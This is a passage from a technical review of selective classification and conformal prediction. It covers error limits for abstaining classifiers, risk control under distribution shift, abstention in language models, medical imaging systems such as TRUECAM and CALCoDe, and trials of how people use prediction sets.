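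The general limit takes one step. The probability that a set has one label and misses the truth can't exceed the probability of any miss, which is at most α. Dividing by the share of single-label sets gives

selective risk ≤ α / P(the set has one label).

With α = 0.1, the limit is 16.7% if 60% of sets have one label, and 50% if 20% do. There is no limit if 10% or fewer do.

With only two classes, an exact formula replaces the limit. A set with both labels can't miss, and an empty set always does, so every other miss is a wrong single-label answer. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, prove that the selective risk is then exactly

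(α − P(empty set)) / P(the set has one label).

Their proof covers full conformal prediction with random tie-breaking and the true label revealed after each case, where the miss rate is exactly α. In split conformal prediction, the miss rate of a single threshold varies with the calibration set, and they point out that earlier papers used the formula without allowing for this. A user can estimate the formula's value by counting sets, without needing labels. At α = 10%, if 20 of 1,000 sets are empty and 600 have one label, the estimate is (100 − 20)/600, or 13.3%.

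A smaller α reduces misses, but it also turns single-label sets into larger ones. In one test, a nearest-neighbour classifier for chemicals gave a single label to at most about 40% of inputs at any α. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) builds sets that more often contain exactly one label, at the same coverage. It often cuts the share of sets with no label or several by about 20%, with a small increase in average set size. In the first example, this would raise the number of single-label sets from 600 to 680 and lower the limit from 16.7% to 14.7%.

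The rule can also pick the wrong inputs to answer. With a LAC cut-off of 0.20, an image with softmax values of 0.55 for "fox" and at most 0.15 for every other label gets one label, so the system answers. An image with 0.75 for "fox" and 0.22 for "dog" gets two labels, so the system abstains, even though the network is more confident.

Sadinle and colleagues note that abstaining is equivalent to returning every label. 90% coverage then limits wrong answers to 10% of all inputs, including those the system abstains on. A system that answers 20% of its inputs could meet that limit and still get half of its answers wrong.

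### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow developed the classical rule for abstention in papers of 1957 and 1970. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and abstaining costs λ. If the most likely label has probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average, so the system should answer when

p ≥ 1 − λ.

With λ = 0.1, the rule answers only when the top label is at least 90% likely. If the probabilities are the true ones, no other rule has a lower average loss, and selective risk is at most λ because each answered input has at most a λ chance of error.

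Neither result holds when softmax values differ from the true probabilities. If only 80% of the answers a network gives with 0.95 confidence are correct, the rule accepts those answers even though 20% of them are wrong. Temperature scaling can reduce the problem, but it does not restore the guarantee.

### A threshold chosen by counting errors

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, use the network's confidence only to rank inputs, so it does not have to be a correct probability. They choose a cut-off using labelled examples that the network did not see in training.

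1. Sort the examples by confidence, and pick a cut-off in the middle.
2. Among the m examples above the cut-off, count the wrong answers, e.
3. Find the error rate b at which e or fewer errors in m answers would have a probability of only δ/k, where k is the number of search steps. This b is an upper limit on the selective risk.
4. If b is below the target, try a lower cut-off, which answers more inputs. Otherwise try a higher one. Repeat, halving the range each time.

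For a single cut-off and δ = 0.05, 149 answers with no errors are enough to certify a selective risk below 2%, because 0.98¹⁴⁹ is just under 0.05. A search over 5,000 examples takes 13 steps, so each step has to use a stricter level than 0.05.

By the theorem, the true selective risk is at most the reported limit b with probability at least 1 − δ over the labelled sample. The guarantee applies to the one sample the designer has, and it requires independent draws from one distribution. If the confidence scores rank inputs badly, the reported limit can stay far above the target. The proof treats each cut-off as fixed, although the search chooses each one from the results of earlier steps. A stricter method would fix a list of cut-offs in advance and account for all of them in the limit.

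The table shows the error rate on separate test images for δ = 0.001, with answer rates in brackets. The network was a VGG-16 for the two CIFAR benchmarks and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

| Target | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 1.5% (85%) | 1.9% (21%) | 1.6% (26%) |
| 5% | 4.9% (96%) | 4.1% (45%) | 4.7% (49%) |
| 10% | not needed | 9.4% (60%) | 9.9% (65%) |
| 20% | not needed | 18.1% (78%) | 19.6% (87%) |

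The CIFAR-10 network was wrong 6.5% of the time when it answered every input, so the two higher targets required no abstention. These networks are old, and more accurate ones would answer more often at the same targets.

The answer rate depends heavily on how well the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared the top softmax value with Monte Carlo dropout, a measure based on random changes to the network. When a VGG-16 answered 60% of ImageNet images, its error rate was 10% with the softmax value and more than 20% with dropout.

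### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control extends conformal prediction from misses to other kinds of loss. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, consider a loss between 0 and B that can only fall as a setting λ becomes more cautious. In a scan of a tumour, for example, the loss could be the share of tumour pixels that the system fails to mark, which falls as it marks more pixels. The method picks the smallest λ for which

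(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where Lᵢ is the loss on calibration example i, and B stands in for the unknown loss on the new case. If the data are exchangeable, the expected loss on a new case is at most α, averaged over calibration sets. With a loss of 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, this is ordinary split conformal prediction. On scans of gut polyps, a limit of 10% gave an average loss of 9.9%.

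The method can limit wrong answers as a share of all inputs, because a higher confidence cut-off can only remove some of them. It can't limit selective risk directly, because selective risk is a ratio and the cut-off changes both parts. Let "answered" and "wrong" each be 1 or 0. Selective risk is at most α when the average of

answered × (wrong − α)

is at most zero. Suppose the designer raises the cut-off until it excludes one more example. If the answer was wrong, its term falls from 1 − α to 0. If the answer was right, its term rises from −α to 0. The loss therefore moves in both directions, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for such losses the method can fail almost completely, with an expected loss close to B whatever the value of α.

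Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, replaces the requirement that the loss can only fall with one of stability. Consider the method that simply picks the lowest cut-off whose error rate on the answered calibration examples is at most α. Let K be the largest number of places by which the cut-off moves in the ranking when someone removes a single example. His argument gives

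selective risk ≤ α + 2 · max(α, 1 − α) · E[K] / [(n + 1) · answer rate].

The published corollary omits the answer rate, but converting the average loss to the selective risk requires dividing by it. With α = 0.1, 1,000 examples, an answer rate of 60% and E[K] = 5, the limit is about 11.5%. K is small when the network's confidence ranks inputs well. It can be large when the error rate stays close to α over a long stretch of the ranking, because one example can then move the cut-off a long way. The designer can estimate E[K] by resampling the calibration data, but this makes the guarantee approximate. The guarantee is also an average over calibration sets, unlike that of Geifman and El-Yaniv.

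The same problem limits the guarantees of other versions in different ways. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, let the designer choose from a fixed list of m cut-offs and show that, with n examples, the expected loss can exceed its limit by an amount of order √(log m / n). Ignoring constants, this is 0.07 for 100 cut-offs and 1,000 examples. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) gives a guarantee that holds only as the amount of calibration data goes to infinity.

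### Calibrating on the inputs the system keeps

Some systems show users prediction sets only for the inputs they keep, so the relevant coverage is among those inputs. If the rule for keeping inputs is fixed in advance and applied to each input separately, the designer can also apply it to the calibration examples and compute the threshold only from those that pass. The kept calibration examples and a kept new case are exchangeable, so the rank argument gives at least 90% coverage among kept inputs. If 600 of 1,000 calibration examples pass, the threshold is the 541st smallest of their scores.

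A rule such as "keep sets with at most five labels" needs more care, because set size depends on a threshold that also comes from the calibration data. One solution is to split these data, using one part to fix the rule and the other to calibrate a new threshold on the examples that the rule keeps. The new threshold may be higher than the first, so an input that the system kept because its set had one label can end up with two. The 90% guarantee therefore applies to the final sets, not to the single label in the original set.

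In 2023, Ying Jin and Emmanuel Candès developed a related method called conformal selection. It controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of errors among the selected cases.

### What distribution shift does to these guarantees

Chow's limit applies to each input separately, so it still holds under covariate shift if the probabilities are right. The other guarantees are averages over the inputs that the system answers or keeps, and they can fail when the mix of inputs changes. Suppose a wildlife classifier is wrong on 2% of the daytime photographs it answers and 20% of the night-time ones. If nine in ten answers concern daytime photographs, selective risk is 3.8%. If only half do, it is 11%, even though the error rate within each group is the same.

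When the relation between inputs and labels changes, Chow's rule fails too unless someone updates the probabilities. The single-label limit still holds with the actual miss rate in place of α, but the user doesn't know that rate and may not be able to tell from set size that it has risen. In Kasa and Taylor's tests, a Vision Transformer's LAC sets stayed just as small on ImageNet-A while coverage nearly halved.

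In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) study what a designer can still certify under covariate shift, given labelled examples from before the shift and unlabelled inputs from deployment. They require the system to answer at least a share β of deployment inputs, with at most a share α of those answers wrong. Without the first condition, a system could meet the second by answering almost nothing.

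They assume that the shift from calibration to deployment doesn't change the chance that the system's answer to any given input is wrong, and that the likelihood ratio w(x), also called the density ratio, never exceeds a known bound B. With B = 10, no kind of question may be more than ten times as common in deployment as in calibration.

These assumptions are not enough when the ratio is unknown. For α = β = 50% and B of at least 2, Liu and colleagues prove that no matter how much data there is, any valid method will refuse at least half the time in some case where certification should be possible. Their practical method therefore adds a third assumption, that the inputs fall into K groups, fixed in advance, and the ratio is constant within each group.

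1. Estimate each group's ratio from its frequency before and after the shift.
2. For each cut-off on a list fixed in advance, compute an upper limit on the weighted average of answered × (wrong − α), using the labelled examples.
3. Compute a lower limit on the answer rate, using the unlabelled deployment inputs.
4. Certify a cut-off if the first limit is below zero by a margin that allows for errors in the ratios, and the second is at least β. If no cut-off passes both tests, refuse.

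The method can return no cut-off because it has too little data, or because no cut-off can meet both requirements. More data helps only in the first case, and the amount needed grows rapidly as β approaches the highest answer rate possible at error level α. Halving the gap between β and that rate roughly quadruples the amount of both labelled and unlabelled data needed.

The method ever issued a certificate in only 8 of 1,024 simulated settings, compared with 583 for a version that knew the true ratios. Neither version issued a false certificate. A simpler method that treated its estimates as exact issued certificates in all 1,024 settings, and in 662 of them it issued false certificates significantly too often. In one setting, the first method needed about a million examples to issue a certificate every time, 64 times as many as the version that knew the true ratios.

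The test on real data used questions about Wikipedia articles for calibration and about news stories for deployment. The targets were an answer rate of at least 60% and a selective risk of at most 10%. The method refused to certify in all 2,000 runs, half with Llama-3-8B and half with the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Liu and colleagues checked the labels afterward and estimated that, at a 10% error rate, Llama-3-8B could answer only 5% of the questions and DeepSeek-V4-Flash only 21%, so neither could meet both targets. Without this check, the refusals would be weak evidence, because a method this cautious would probably refuse many feasible targets too. The simpler method certified Llama-3-8B in 99.9% of runs, although the actual error rate was 28%.

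A certificate can still be false if the assumptions behind it are false. In an artificial test, Liu and colleagues let the ratio vary within groups in a way linked to errors. The method then issued false certificates, and nothing in its calculations revealed the problem.

### Abstaining when the set is large

In their audit of vision-language models, Sharma and Dutta tested a looser rule on ImageNet-Sketch, keeping an image if its APS set had at most five labels. The thresholds again came from ordinary ImageNet photographs. "Accuracy" in the table is the share of images on which the model's top answer was right.

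| Model | Accuracy, all images | Images with one label | Accuracy on these | Images with at most five | Coverage on these | Accuracy on these |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 48% | 18% | 89% | 47% | 88% | 69% |
| OpenCLIP | 56% | 29% | 91% | 62% | 90% | 73% |
| SigLIP | 66% | 41% | 92% | 74% | 90% | 77% |

Keeping only small sets brought coverage close to 90%, compared with about 86% over all sketches. But a system that gave only its top answer on the remaining images would still have been wrong 23–31% of the time, so the sets are useful here only if someone can choose the right label from a short list.

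The single-label rule's error rate was far below its limit. CLIP's sets missed 14% of all sketches and 18% of the sets had one label, so the limit was about 77%, but the actual error rate was 11%. Most misses were in larger sets. This result comes from one dataset and has no formal guarantee, because the rule selects images by the model's own output and the data had shifted.

Set size was no better than ordinary confidence for choosing which images to keep. When Sharma and Dutta instead kept the same number of images with the highest top softmax values, coverage differed by only about one percentage point, and accuracy was slightly higher. The five-label rule leaves the difficult sketches for someone else to handle, with or without Conf-OT, which adjusts the scores using unlabelled sketches. Adding Conf-OT raised coverage on the kept images to 91–92% while keeping nearly as many.

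### When the true class is not on the list

All these methods assume that the true label is among the candidates. If a wildlife classifier has no label for an animal that has just moved into the area, no prediction set for an image of that animal can contain the right answer. If 5% of deployment images show such animals and coverage is 90% on the rest, overall coverage is 85.5%. Returning every label would raise it only to 95%.

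The effect on selective risk can be larger. Suppose a system answers 60% of images of listed animals, gets 5% of those answers wrong, and also answers half of the images of unlisted animals. If unlisted animals make up 5% of all images, selective risk rises from 5% to 9%, because every answer about an unlisted animal is wrong.

An empty set can indicate that no listed label fits, and Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues treat it as a separate reason to abstain. But softmax values always add up to one, so a network may give "fox" a value of 0.97 for a kind of animal that was not in its training data. The set then contains only "fox", so the system gives that answer instead of abstaining.

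Ngnie proves in *CP-POL + PPI* that no test based on the inputs alone can reliably detect unlisted classes without further assumptions. If a new skin disease looked exactly like eczema, for instance, the photographs would be the same whether all the patients had eczema or some had the new disease, so no test could distinguish the two cases. Ngnie's method, CP-POL, combines split conformal prediction over the known labels with a calibrated test for new ones. Its strong guarantees require assumptions about how the new classes differ from the known ones, and Ngnie tested it only in simulations.

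Another option is to add labelled examples of unlisted classes to the calibration data. The method of Geifman and El-Yaniv uses only whether each answer was right, so it can count every answer about an unlisted animal as an error. Its guarantee then includes such cases, provided they are as common in deployment as in calibration.

### Language models that decline to answer

The same approach suits language models because it needs only a confidence ranking and a way to mark answers right or wrong. In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) rank answers by semantic entropy. They sample ten answers to each question, group those with the same meaning, and measure how widely the answers spread over the groups. A wrong answer repeated all ten times therefore ranks as highly confident.

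For each of K entropy limits fixed in advance, they count the errors among the accepted calibration answers and compute an upper bound on the error rate at level δ/K. They then choose the highest limit whose bound is at most α. With probability at least 1 − δ, either no limit qualifies or the chosen one has a selective risk of at most α. The proof assumes that the questions are drawn independently from one distribution.

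They tested seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, none near the current frontier, on 100 random splits of each benchmark. The table shows results for four of them on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, with answer rates in brackets.

| Model | Error rate, answering everything | 5% target | 10% target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 4.4% (66%) | 9.2% (87%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 4.1% (39%) | 9.0% (61%) |
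| Qwen2.5-3B | 23.9% | 4.0% (18%) | 9.0% (62%) |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 5.5% (4%) | 7.1% (13%) |

At the 5% target, no entropy limit qualified in 34 of the 100 splits for Qwen2.5-3B and 86 for Vicuna-13B, so their figures are averages over the remaining splits. Vicuna's average error rate in those splits was above the target. The guarantee counts a split with no qualifying limit as a success, so it doesn't ensure that most of the limits found for a weak model keep the error rate within the target.

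On TriviaQA, where models write free-form answers, average error rates were 8.6–9.2% against a 10% target, and answer rates ranged from 52% to nearly 100%. An answer counted as correct if its computed similarity to the reference was high enough, so the guarantee applies to that measure of correctness.

The experimental results support the approach in practice, but the proof does not cover them because the experiments used a weaker procedure than the theorem requires. Dong and Shinnou tested every entropy value in the calibration data at level δ instead of δ/K, arguing that the error rate changes almost steadily with the limit. Fixed-sequence testing, a standard method, allows the full δ for each test, but it has to stop at the first failure. Dong and Shinnou's published algorithm instead continues and keeps the last limit that passes.

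A model can also abstain partway through an answer. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) train a small classifier on a model's internal states to estimate, after each token, the probability that the final answer will be correct. The model stops when this probability falls below r, the value of abstaining relative to that of a correct answer. This is Chow's rule with r = 1 − λ, applied after each token.

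A small Phi-3 model answered 16% of difficult mathematics problems correctly when it never abstained. When it abstained on 90% of the problems, it was right on 64% of the rest, compared with 34% for earlier methods. A Qwen2.5 model's accuracy rose from 43% to 91%, compared with 75% for the best alternative. Davidov and colleagues prove that their rule is at least as good as never abstaining if the estimated probabilities are exact, but they give no limit on the error rate when the estimates are inexact.

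## Prediction sets in medical imaging and human decisions

When a system abstains or returns several labels, a person has to make the final decision, so the value of the sets depends on what that person can do with them as well as on coverage. Medical imaging is a demanding case because hospitals differ in their scanners and patients, and many diagnostic tasks have only two possible answers.

### Skin lesions and tumour tissue

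Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, tested APS sets on sorting skin lesion images from HAM10000 into seven conditions and on recognising tumour in small patches of tissue from Camelyon17. They trained five ResNet-34 networks for each task, with average accuracies of 78% on skin and 98% on tissue. They calibrated on 500 skin images and 1,000 tissue patches.

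On new images from the same sources, coverage matched the nominal level in both tasks. The tissue networks were trained on images from three of the five clinics in Camelyon17, and coverage fell below the nominal level on images from the other two. The guarantee also failed when the researchers kept the original clinics and changed only the proportion of tumour patches. Recalibrating on 1,000 labelled patches from the new clinics restored coverage, but every new clinic would have to supply its own labels.

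The change in class proportions is easier to overlook because the images look the same as before. It lowers average coverage when the class with lower coverage becomes more common.

Coverage on the skin images also differed between classes, exceeding the nominal level for moles, the most frequent class, and falling below it for every other condition, including melanoma. A clinic would want the opposite. Separate thresholds for each class would help, but they require enough calibration images of each disease, and Mehrtens and colleagues note that a hospital with that many labelled images might do better to use them to improve the classifier.

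They wrote the paper partly because they had seen the same misunderstandings in their own work, among colleagues and in published studies. One is that 90% coverage is guaranteed for each patient or each group.

Another approach is to keep only the single-label sets and treat them as accurate. On the skin images, these sets contained the true label more often than the nominal level, but this came from the network's own confidence. Conformal calibration does not control their error rate beyond the loose limit described in the previous section. Mehrtens and colleagues instead recommend choosing a confidence cut-off by counting errors. That method also needs data, and on the tissue patches it could guarantee higher accuracy with 10,000 calibration patches than with 1,000.

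### When there are only two answers

With two classes, a non-empty set contains one label or both, and a doctor learns almost nothing from a set that contains both. Mehrtens and colleagues describe two systems that meet the same 90% coverage guarantee but differ in how often they give only the correct label. The first gives only the correct label in 80% of cases, both labels in 10% and only the wrong label in 10%. The second gives both labels in 90% of cases and only the wrong label in the other 10%.

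A longer list of labels doesn't necessarily solve this problem, because treatment may depend on a single distinction. When Mehrtens and colleagues grouped the seven skin conditions into benign and malignant, most of the sets became uninformative. A set of two benign conditions could reassure a doctor, but if the set includes both a benign and a malignant condition, the doctor still can't tell from it whether the lesion is malignant.

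### TRUECAM: abstaining on lung cancer slides

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis*, built TRUECAM, a system that distinguishes the two main subtypes of non-small-cell lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, in scanned microscope slides. If the prediction set contains both subtypes, TRUECAM abstains and passes the case to a pathologist.

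1. A modified network, ending in a Gaussian process, keeps unusual images far from familiar ones in its internal features and is less certain about them.
2. The system cuts each slide into small tiles and groups them by their features. It discards the group in which the two subtypes are most mixed, since those tiles often show inflammation or other tissue that doesn't help to tell the subtypes apart.
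3. Split conformal prediction with the LAC score produces a set for each patient.
4. A separate check rejects slides that don't belong to the task, such as healthy lung tissue. Conformal risk control then enlarges the sets to allow for the slides that the check misses.

The main test used Inception-v3, an older image network, and slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive. Without TRUECAM, the network misclassified about 14 of 89 test patients. With TRUECAM at 95% nominal coverage, the system abstained on about 15 patients and misclassified fewer than four. The selective risk, which is the error rate among patients the system did classify, was therefore about 5%, compared with 16% for the original network. Some of the gain came from a better classifier, since the modified network raised accuracy from 84.3% to 87.5% before any abstention.

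At 99% nominal coverage, errors fell to about 1% of all patients, but the system answered far fewer cases and left most of the work to the pathologist. Published comparisons with another method imply that only about 37 of the 89 patients received a single correct subtype before any tiles were discarded, and discarding tiles did not raise that number. On a second archive, CPTAC, the corresponding figure was about 66 of 316 patients.

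The network had learned only from TCGA, so CPTAC was an external test of it. CPTAC was not an external test of the threshold, because Zhang and colleagues computed a new one from 100 CPTAC patients and tested it on the other 316. Their result therefore supports recalibration at each hospital but doesn't show that an old threshold would have kept its coverage. They also trained and tested within a third collection, 3,123 slides from Queen Mary Hospital in Hong Kong. TRUECAM improved on the original Inception-v3 there, and on pathology foundation models in 15 of 16 comparisons of classification performance.

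When half of the slides showed healthy tissue, coverage without the check for unsuitable slides was 47.7%, against a target of 95%. This is close to the expected 47.5%, because neither subtype is a correct label for healthy tissue and 95% coverage on the other half of the slides gives 47.5% overall. A check strict enough to catch 98% of the healthy slides raised coverage to 93.1%, but it also rejected 13.1% of the cancer slides. Adding conformal risk control brought coverage close to 95% for every mixture tested, but led to more abstentions.

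The healthy slides came from the same archive as the cancer slides, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the cut-off might work less well on unexpected material. They also did not test TRUECAM with pathologists making the final decisions, so although abstaining reduces the system's own errors, the experiments don't show how accurately or quickly people would handle the cases it passes on.

### CALCoDe: protecting the weakest class

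A skin classifier has more possible answers, so a prediction set can rule out some diagnoses without choosing one. *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (Akhtar and Tanveer, 2026) addresses the diseases that such sets tend to miss. Its method, CALCoDe, works with a frozen vision-language model and does not assume that the rarest disease is the one at risk of being missed.

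1. On held-out images, find the classes whose coverage is below 90%. Add any class with too few images to judge.
2. On separate calibration data, compute a 95% threshold for each of these classes.
3. For a new image, compute a local threshold, which gives more weight to calibration images with similar features.
4. For each class at risk, use the higher of its own threshold and the local one. For all other classes, use the local threshold.

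A further check passes an image to a doctor if it looks less typical than about 95% of familiar images. The deferral rate is the share of images passed on. Coverage is measured among the remaining images, which are called accepted.

Akhtar and Tanveer calibrated on HAM10000 and tested on ISIC 2019, a collection of skin images with different patients and imaging conditions. The table shows averages over four vision-language models at 95% nominal coverage. LCP-VLM uses only a local threshold, and sTACP gives extra protection to classes that are rare in the calibration data.

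| Method | Average coverage | Worst-class coverage | Average set size (of 7) | Deferral rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Class thresholds | 93.8% | 80.9% | 6.08 | none |
| LCP-VLM | 97.3% | 86.4% | 6.45 | none |
| sTACP | 97.0% | 92.6% | 6.74 | none |
| CALCoDe | 98.9% | 97.0% | 6.71 | 13.2% |

CALCoDe had the highest coverage for the worst class, at 97.0%, but its sets left out only 0.29 of the seven labels on average. Dropping labels at random to reach the same average size would cover every class about 96% of the time, which is barely worse.

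The result was more convincing for BiomedCLIP, one of the four models. CALCoDe's sets for this model averaged 6.27 labels and had 97.0% coverage in the worst class, while random sets of that size would have about 90%. LCP-VLM's coverage of actinic keratosis, a lesion that can turn into cancer, was only 77.0%. Ordinary class thresholds also did fairly well on BiomedCLIP, with 92.8% coverage in the worst class and 5.90 labels per set. They deferred no cases, while CALCoDe deferred 20.3%.

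CALCoDe's deferrals contributed little to coverage. Averaged over two test collections, ISIC 2019 and PAD-UFES-20, removing the check that triggers deferrals lowered the deferral rate from 22.6% to zero, while worst-class coverage rose from 97.9% to 98.3% and set size barely changed. PAD-UFES-20 contains ordinary clinical photographs, whereas the calibration images were magnified. On that collection, CALCoDe's sets included an average of 4.99 of the five labels, and it still deferred 32.1% of cases. Akhtar and Tanveer conclude that adjusting thresholds cannot separate diseases that the model's features do not separate.

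CALCoDe guarantees 95% coverage for the protected classes if their accepted cases are exchangeable with the accepted calibration cases. The researchers don't claim this for a new hospital, so the figures in the table are measurements and not guarantees.

### What people do with the sets

None of these medical tests included people making decisions. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial with 450 paid participants on three tasks that need no special training. Participants identified an object photographed from an awkward angle and shown for 0.22 seconds, the emotion in an online comment, or the kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to.

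For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's top three labels and 50 saw a RAPS set. The researchers gave the sets the same nominal coverage as the top-three lists and told participants this coverage. The last two columns of the table show the benefit of the sets as Cohen's d, which is the difference in average accuracy divided by the typical spread between participants. A value of 0.5 is usually considered a medium effect.

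| Task | Possible labels | Model's own accuracy | Average set size | Benefit over no help | Benefit over top three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objects | 20 | 83.3% | 1.68 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 10 | 67.2% | 2.49 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 20 | 91.1% | 1.82 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

All six benefits were statistically significant. In the emotion task, people were right 59.1% of the time with the sets and 55.4% with the top three. In a follow-up with another 50 people, accuracy was 56.9% with less efficient sets, which averaged 2.77 labels but had the same nominal coverage. There was no consistent effect on speed.

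But the model alone was right on 67.2% of the comments, so replacing the people with its top answer would have helped more than giving them sets. The same was true of the name task. People outperformed the model only in the object task. Sets also lowered accuracy for some objects that the model recognised poorly, such as bandages and batteries.

The sets helped most when they contained a single label. The trial had no group that saw only the model's top answer, so it can't show how much of the benefit a single suggestion would have provided.

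Participants chose an answer from the set about as often as the stated coverage suggested, for example 92% of the time when it was 92%. This is reassuring if the stated coverage is accurate, but if a shift in the data lowered the actual coverage and the display still showed 92%, people might trust the sets too much. Participants in the trial learned the correct answer after every question, so they had a chance to notice errors that a doctor may not discover for months.

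### Familiar and corrupted images

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) compared prediction sets with single predictions in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. Hullman had reported early results from this study on the blog. Each of the 600 participants labelled 16 ImageNet images and was shown the model's top label, its top ten labels, a 95% RAPS set or no prediction. The top label and top ten came with their softmax values. Four of the images were in-distribution, and the other 12 had severe artificial blur, frost or snow.

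The full results confirm that sets gave no advantage on familiar images, where people were less accurate with them than with the top-ten list. Sets gave some advantage on corrupted images, especially when they were small. The corruption made the top predictions much less accurate, but RAPS sets grew enough to keep fairly good coverage. So the benefit depended on the sets adapting to the shift, which they often fail to do.

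This appears to conflict with Cresswell and colleagues, who found sets more useful than a fixed list on familiar data, but the two comparisons differed. Cresswell's participants chose among 10 or 20 labels, with sets of about two, while the ImageNet sets often held ten labels or more. Cresswell's fixed lists also had the same coverage as the sets, whereas the top-ten list in the ImageNet study contained the correct label for 97.9% of familiar images, more than the 95% promised for the sets, and came with probabilities.

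At the end, participants said how much of their possible earnings they would give up to keep their display. The amounts were similar across displays, and if anything people undervalued the prediction sets. Zhang and colleagues also found that people tended to rely too much on predictions, even badly calibrated ones.

### Having to choose from the set

A designer can prevent people from ignoring a prediction set by allowing them to answer only from it. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tested this on a task with 16 possible labels. People who had to choose from the set did better than people who could choose any label.

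The system also learns which coverage level makes people most accurate, instead of fixing it at 90%. It tries different levels and records whether people answer correctly. The set at a lower level is contained in the set at a higher level. The search relies on the assumption that someone who picks the right label from the larger set would also have picked it from the smaller one, if it were still there. Each answer therefore gives information about several levels, so the search needs far fewer trials.

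People who must choose from a prediction set can't be right when it omits the true label, so their accuracy can't exceed the sets' coverage, however skilled they are. Suppose someone is right on 80% of cases when working alone, and 90% of the sets contain the truth. If the sets' misses are unrelated to the person's own errors, the restriction makes the person wrong on 8% of all cases, ones they would have got right alone. If the person is right on 90% of the cases where the set contains the truth, total accuracy is 81%. The net gain is one percentage point, with corrections on 9% of cases and new errors on 8%.

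Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, propose a way to limit counterfactual harm, which occurs when someone who would have been right alone makes an error using a prediction set. They assume that narrowing the options never misleads someone as long as the true label remains. Harm then occurs only when the person would have been right alone and the set leaves out the true label. A designer can count these cases from answers that people gave without help. Enlarging the sets never increases the count, so conformal risk control can keep it below a chosen level.

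The assumption is plausible, but no experiment can verify it directly, because nobody can see how the same person would have answered the same case under both conditions. Using data from two human studies, Straitouri and colleagues found that the sets that made people most accurate on average caused more harm than some other sets.

Distribution shift makes the restriction more dangerous. If coverage in the example fell to 70% and nothing else changed, accuracy would drop to 63%, well below the 80% the person achieves alone. A person who is free to choose any label can sometimes pick the correct one when the set omits it.

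### Unequal benefit across groups

Sets can also help with some groups of cases more than others, and setting a separate threshold for each group can make this worse. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, recruited another 600 participants for three new tasks. Participants identified a person's occupation from a photograph, an occupation from a short biography, or the emotion in an actor's voice. For each task, 50 people worked without help and three groups of 50 each saw a different kind of set. Each person answered 50 questions.

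The table shows how the sets changed the odds of a correct answer, depending on who was in the photograph, text or recording. An odds ratio of 1 means no change. If half of the unaided answers were correct, a ratio of 1.37 would mean that accuracy rose to about 58% with the sets, and 0.91 would mean that it fell to about 48%.

| Task and group | One threshold for all | Separate group thresholds |
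| --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs, younger people | 1.34 | 1.37 |
| Photographs, middle-aged people | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Photographs, older people | 1.08 | 0.91 |
| Photographs, age unknown | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| Biographies, women | 1.46 | 1.91 |
| Biographies, men | 1.63 | 1.44 |
| Voices, women | 1.34 | 1.43 |
| Voices, men | 1.36 | 1.12 |

In all three tasks, using a separate threshold for each group made coverage more equal across groups but made the benefit less equal. For the photographs, the largest gap in coverage between groups fell from 11.4 percentage points to 2.6, while the largest gap in average set size grew from 0.75 labels to 3.16. The model was least accurate on the groups that already benefited least. Reaching 90% coverage for those groups required larger sets, which help the reader less.

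The evidence that sets harmed decisions about older people is weak, since neither of the two 0.91 values differs significantly from 1. The pattern across the three tasks is stronger evidence than any single comparison. The researchers recommend equalizing set sizes across groups instead of coverage, because set size was more closely related to the benefit in their data.

Equal set sizes may not be enough to make decisions fairer. In the same study, a third kind of set, designed for a chosen average size, had nearly equal sizes for men's and women's biographies. Yet the odds ratios were 1.42 for men and 1.91 for women, a gap as large as with separate thresholds. Making set sizes equal can also leave one group with lower coverage. TRUECAM reduced the difference in average set size between racial groups by 42% on TCGA at 90% nominal coverage, but the test did not include pathologists, so it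 is not known whether this would make their decisions fairer.

### What a set is worth to a decision maker

Coverage predicted usefulness poorly in several of these experiments, and Hullman and colleagues give a general reason. They treat a prediction as a signal and ask how much it could improve a decision. A decision maker with calibrated probabilities does best by choosing the action with the lowest expected loss. A prediction set doesn't give the probability of each label, so its best use is not defined without further assumptions.

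Suppose a doctor must decide whether to take a biopsy. On a scale of harm, a biopsy scores 5, sending a patient with melanoma home scores 100, and sending a healthy patient home scores 0. The biopsy is worthwhile if the probability of melanoma is above 5%. The prediction set {benign mole, melanoma} doesn't settle the decision, because it is compatible with a probability of 2%, which would make the biopsy wrong, and with one of 50%, which would make it right.

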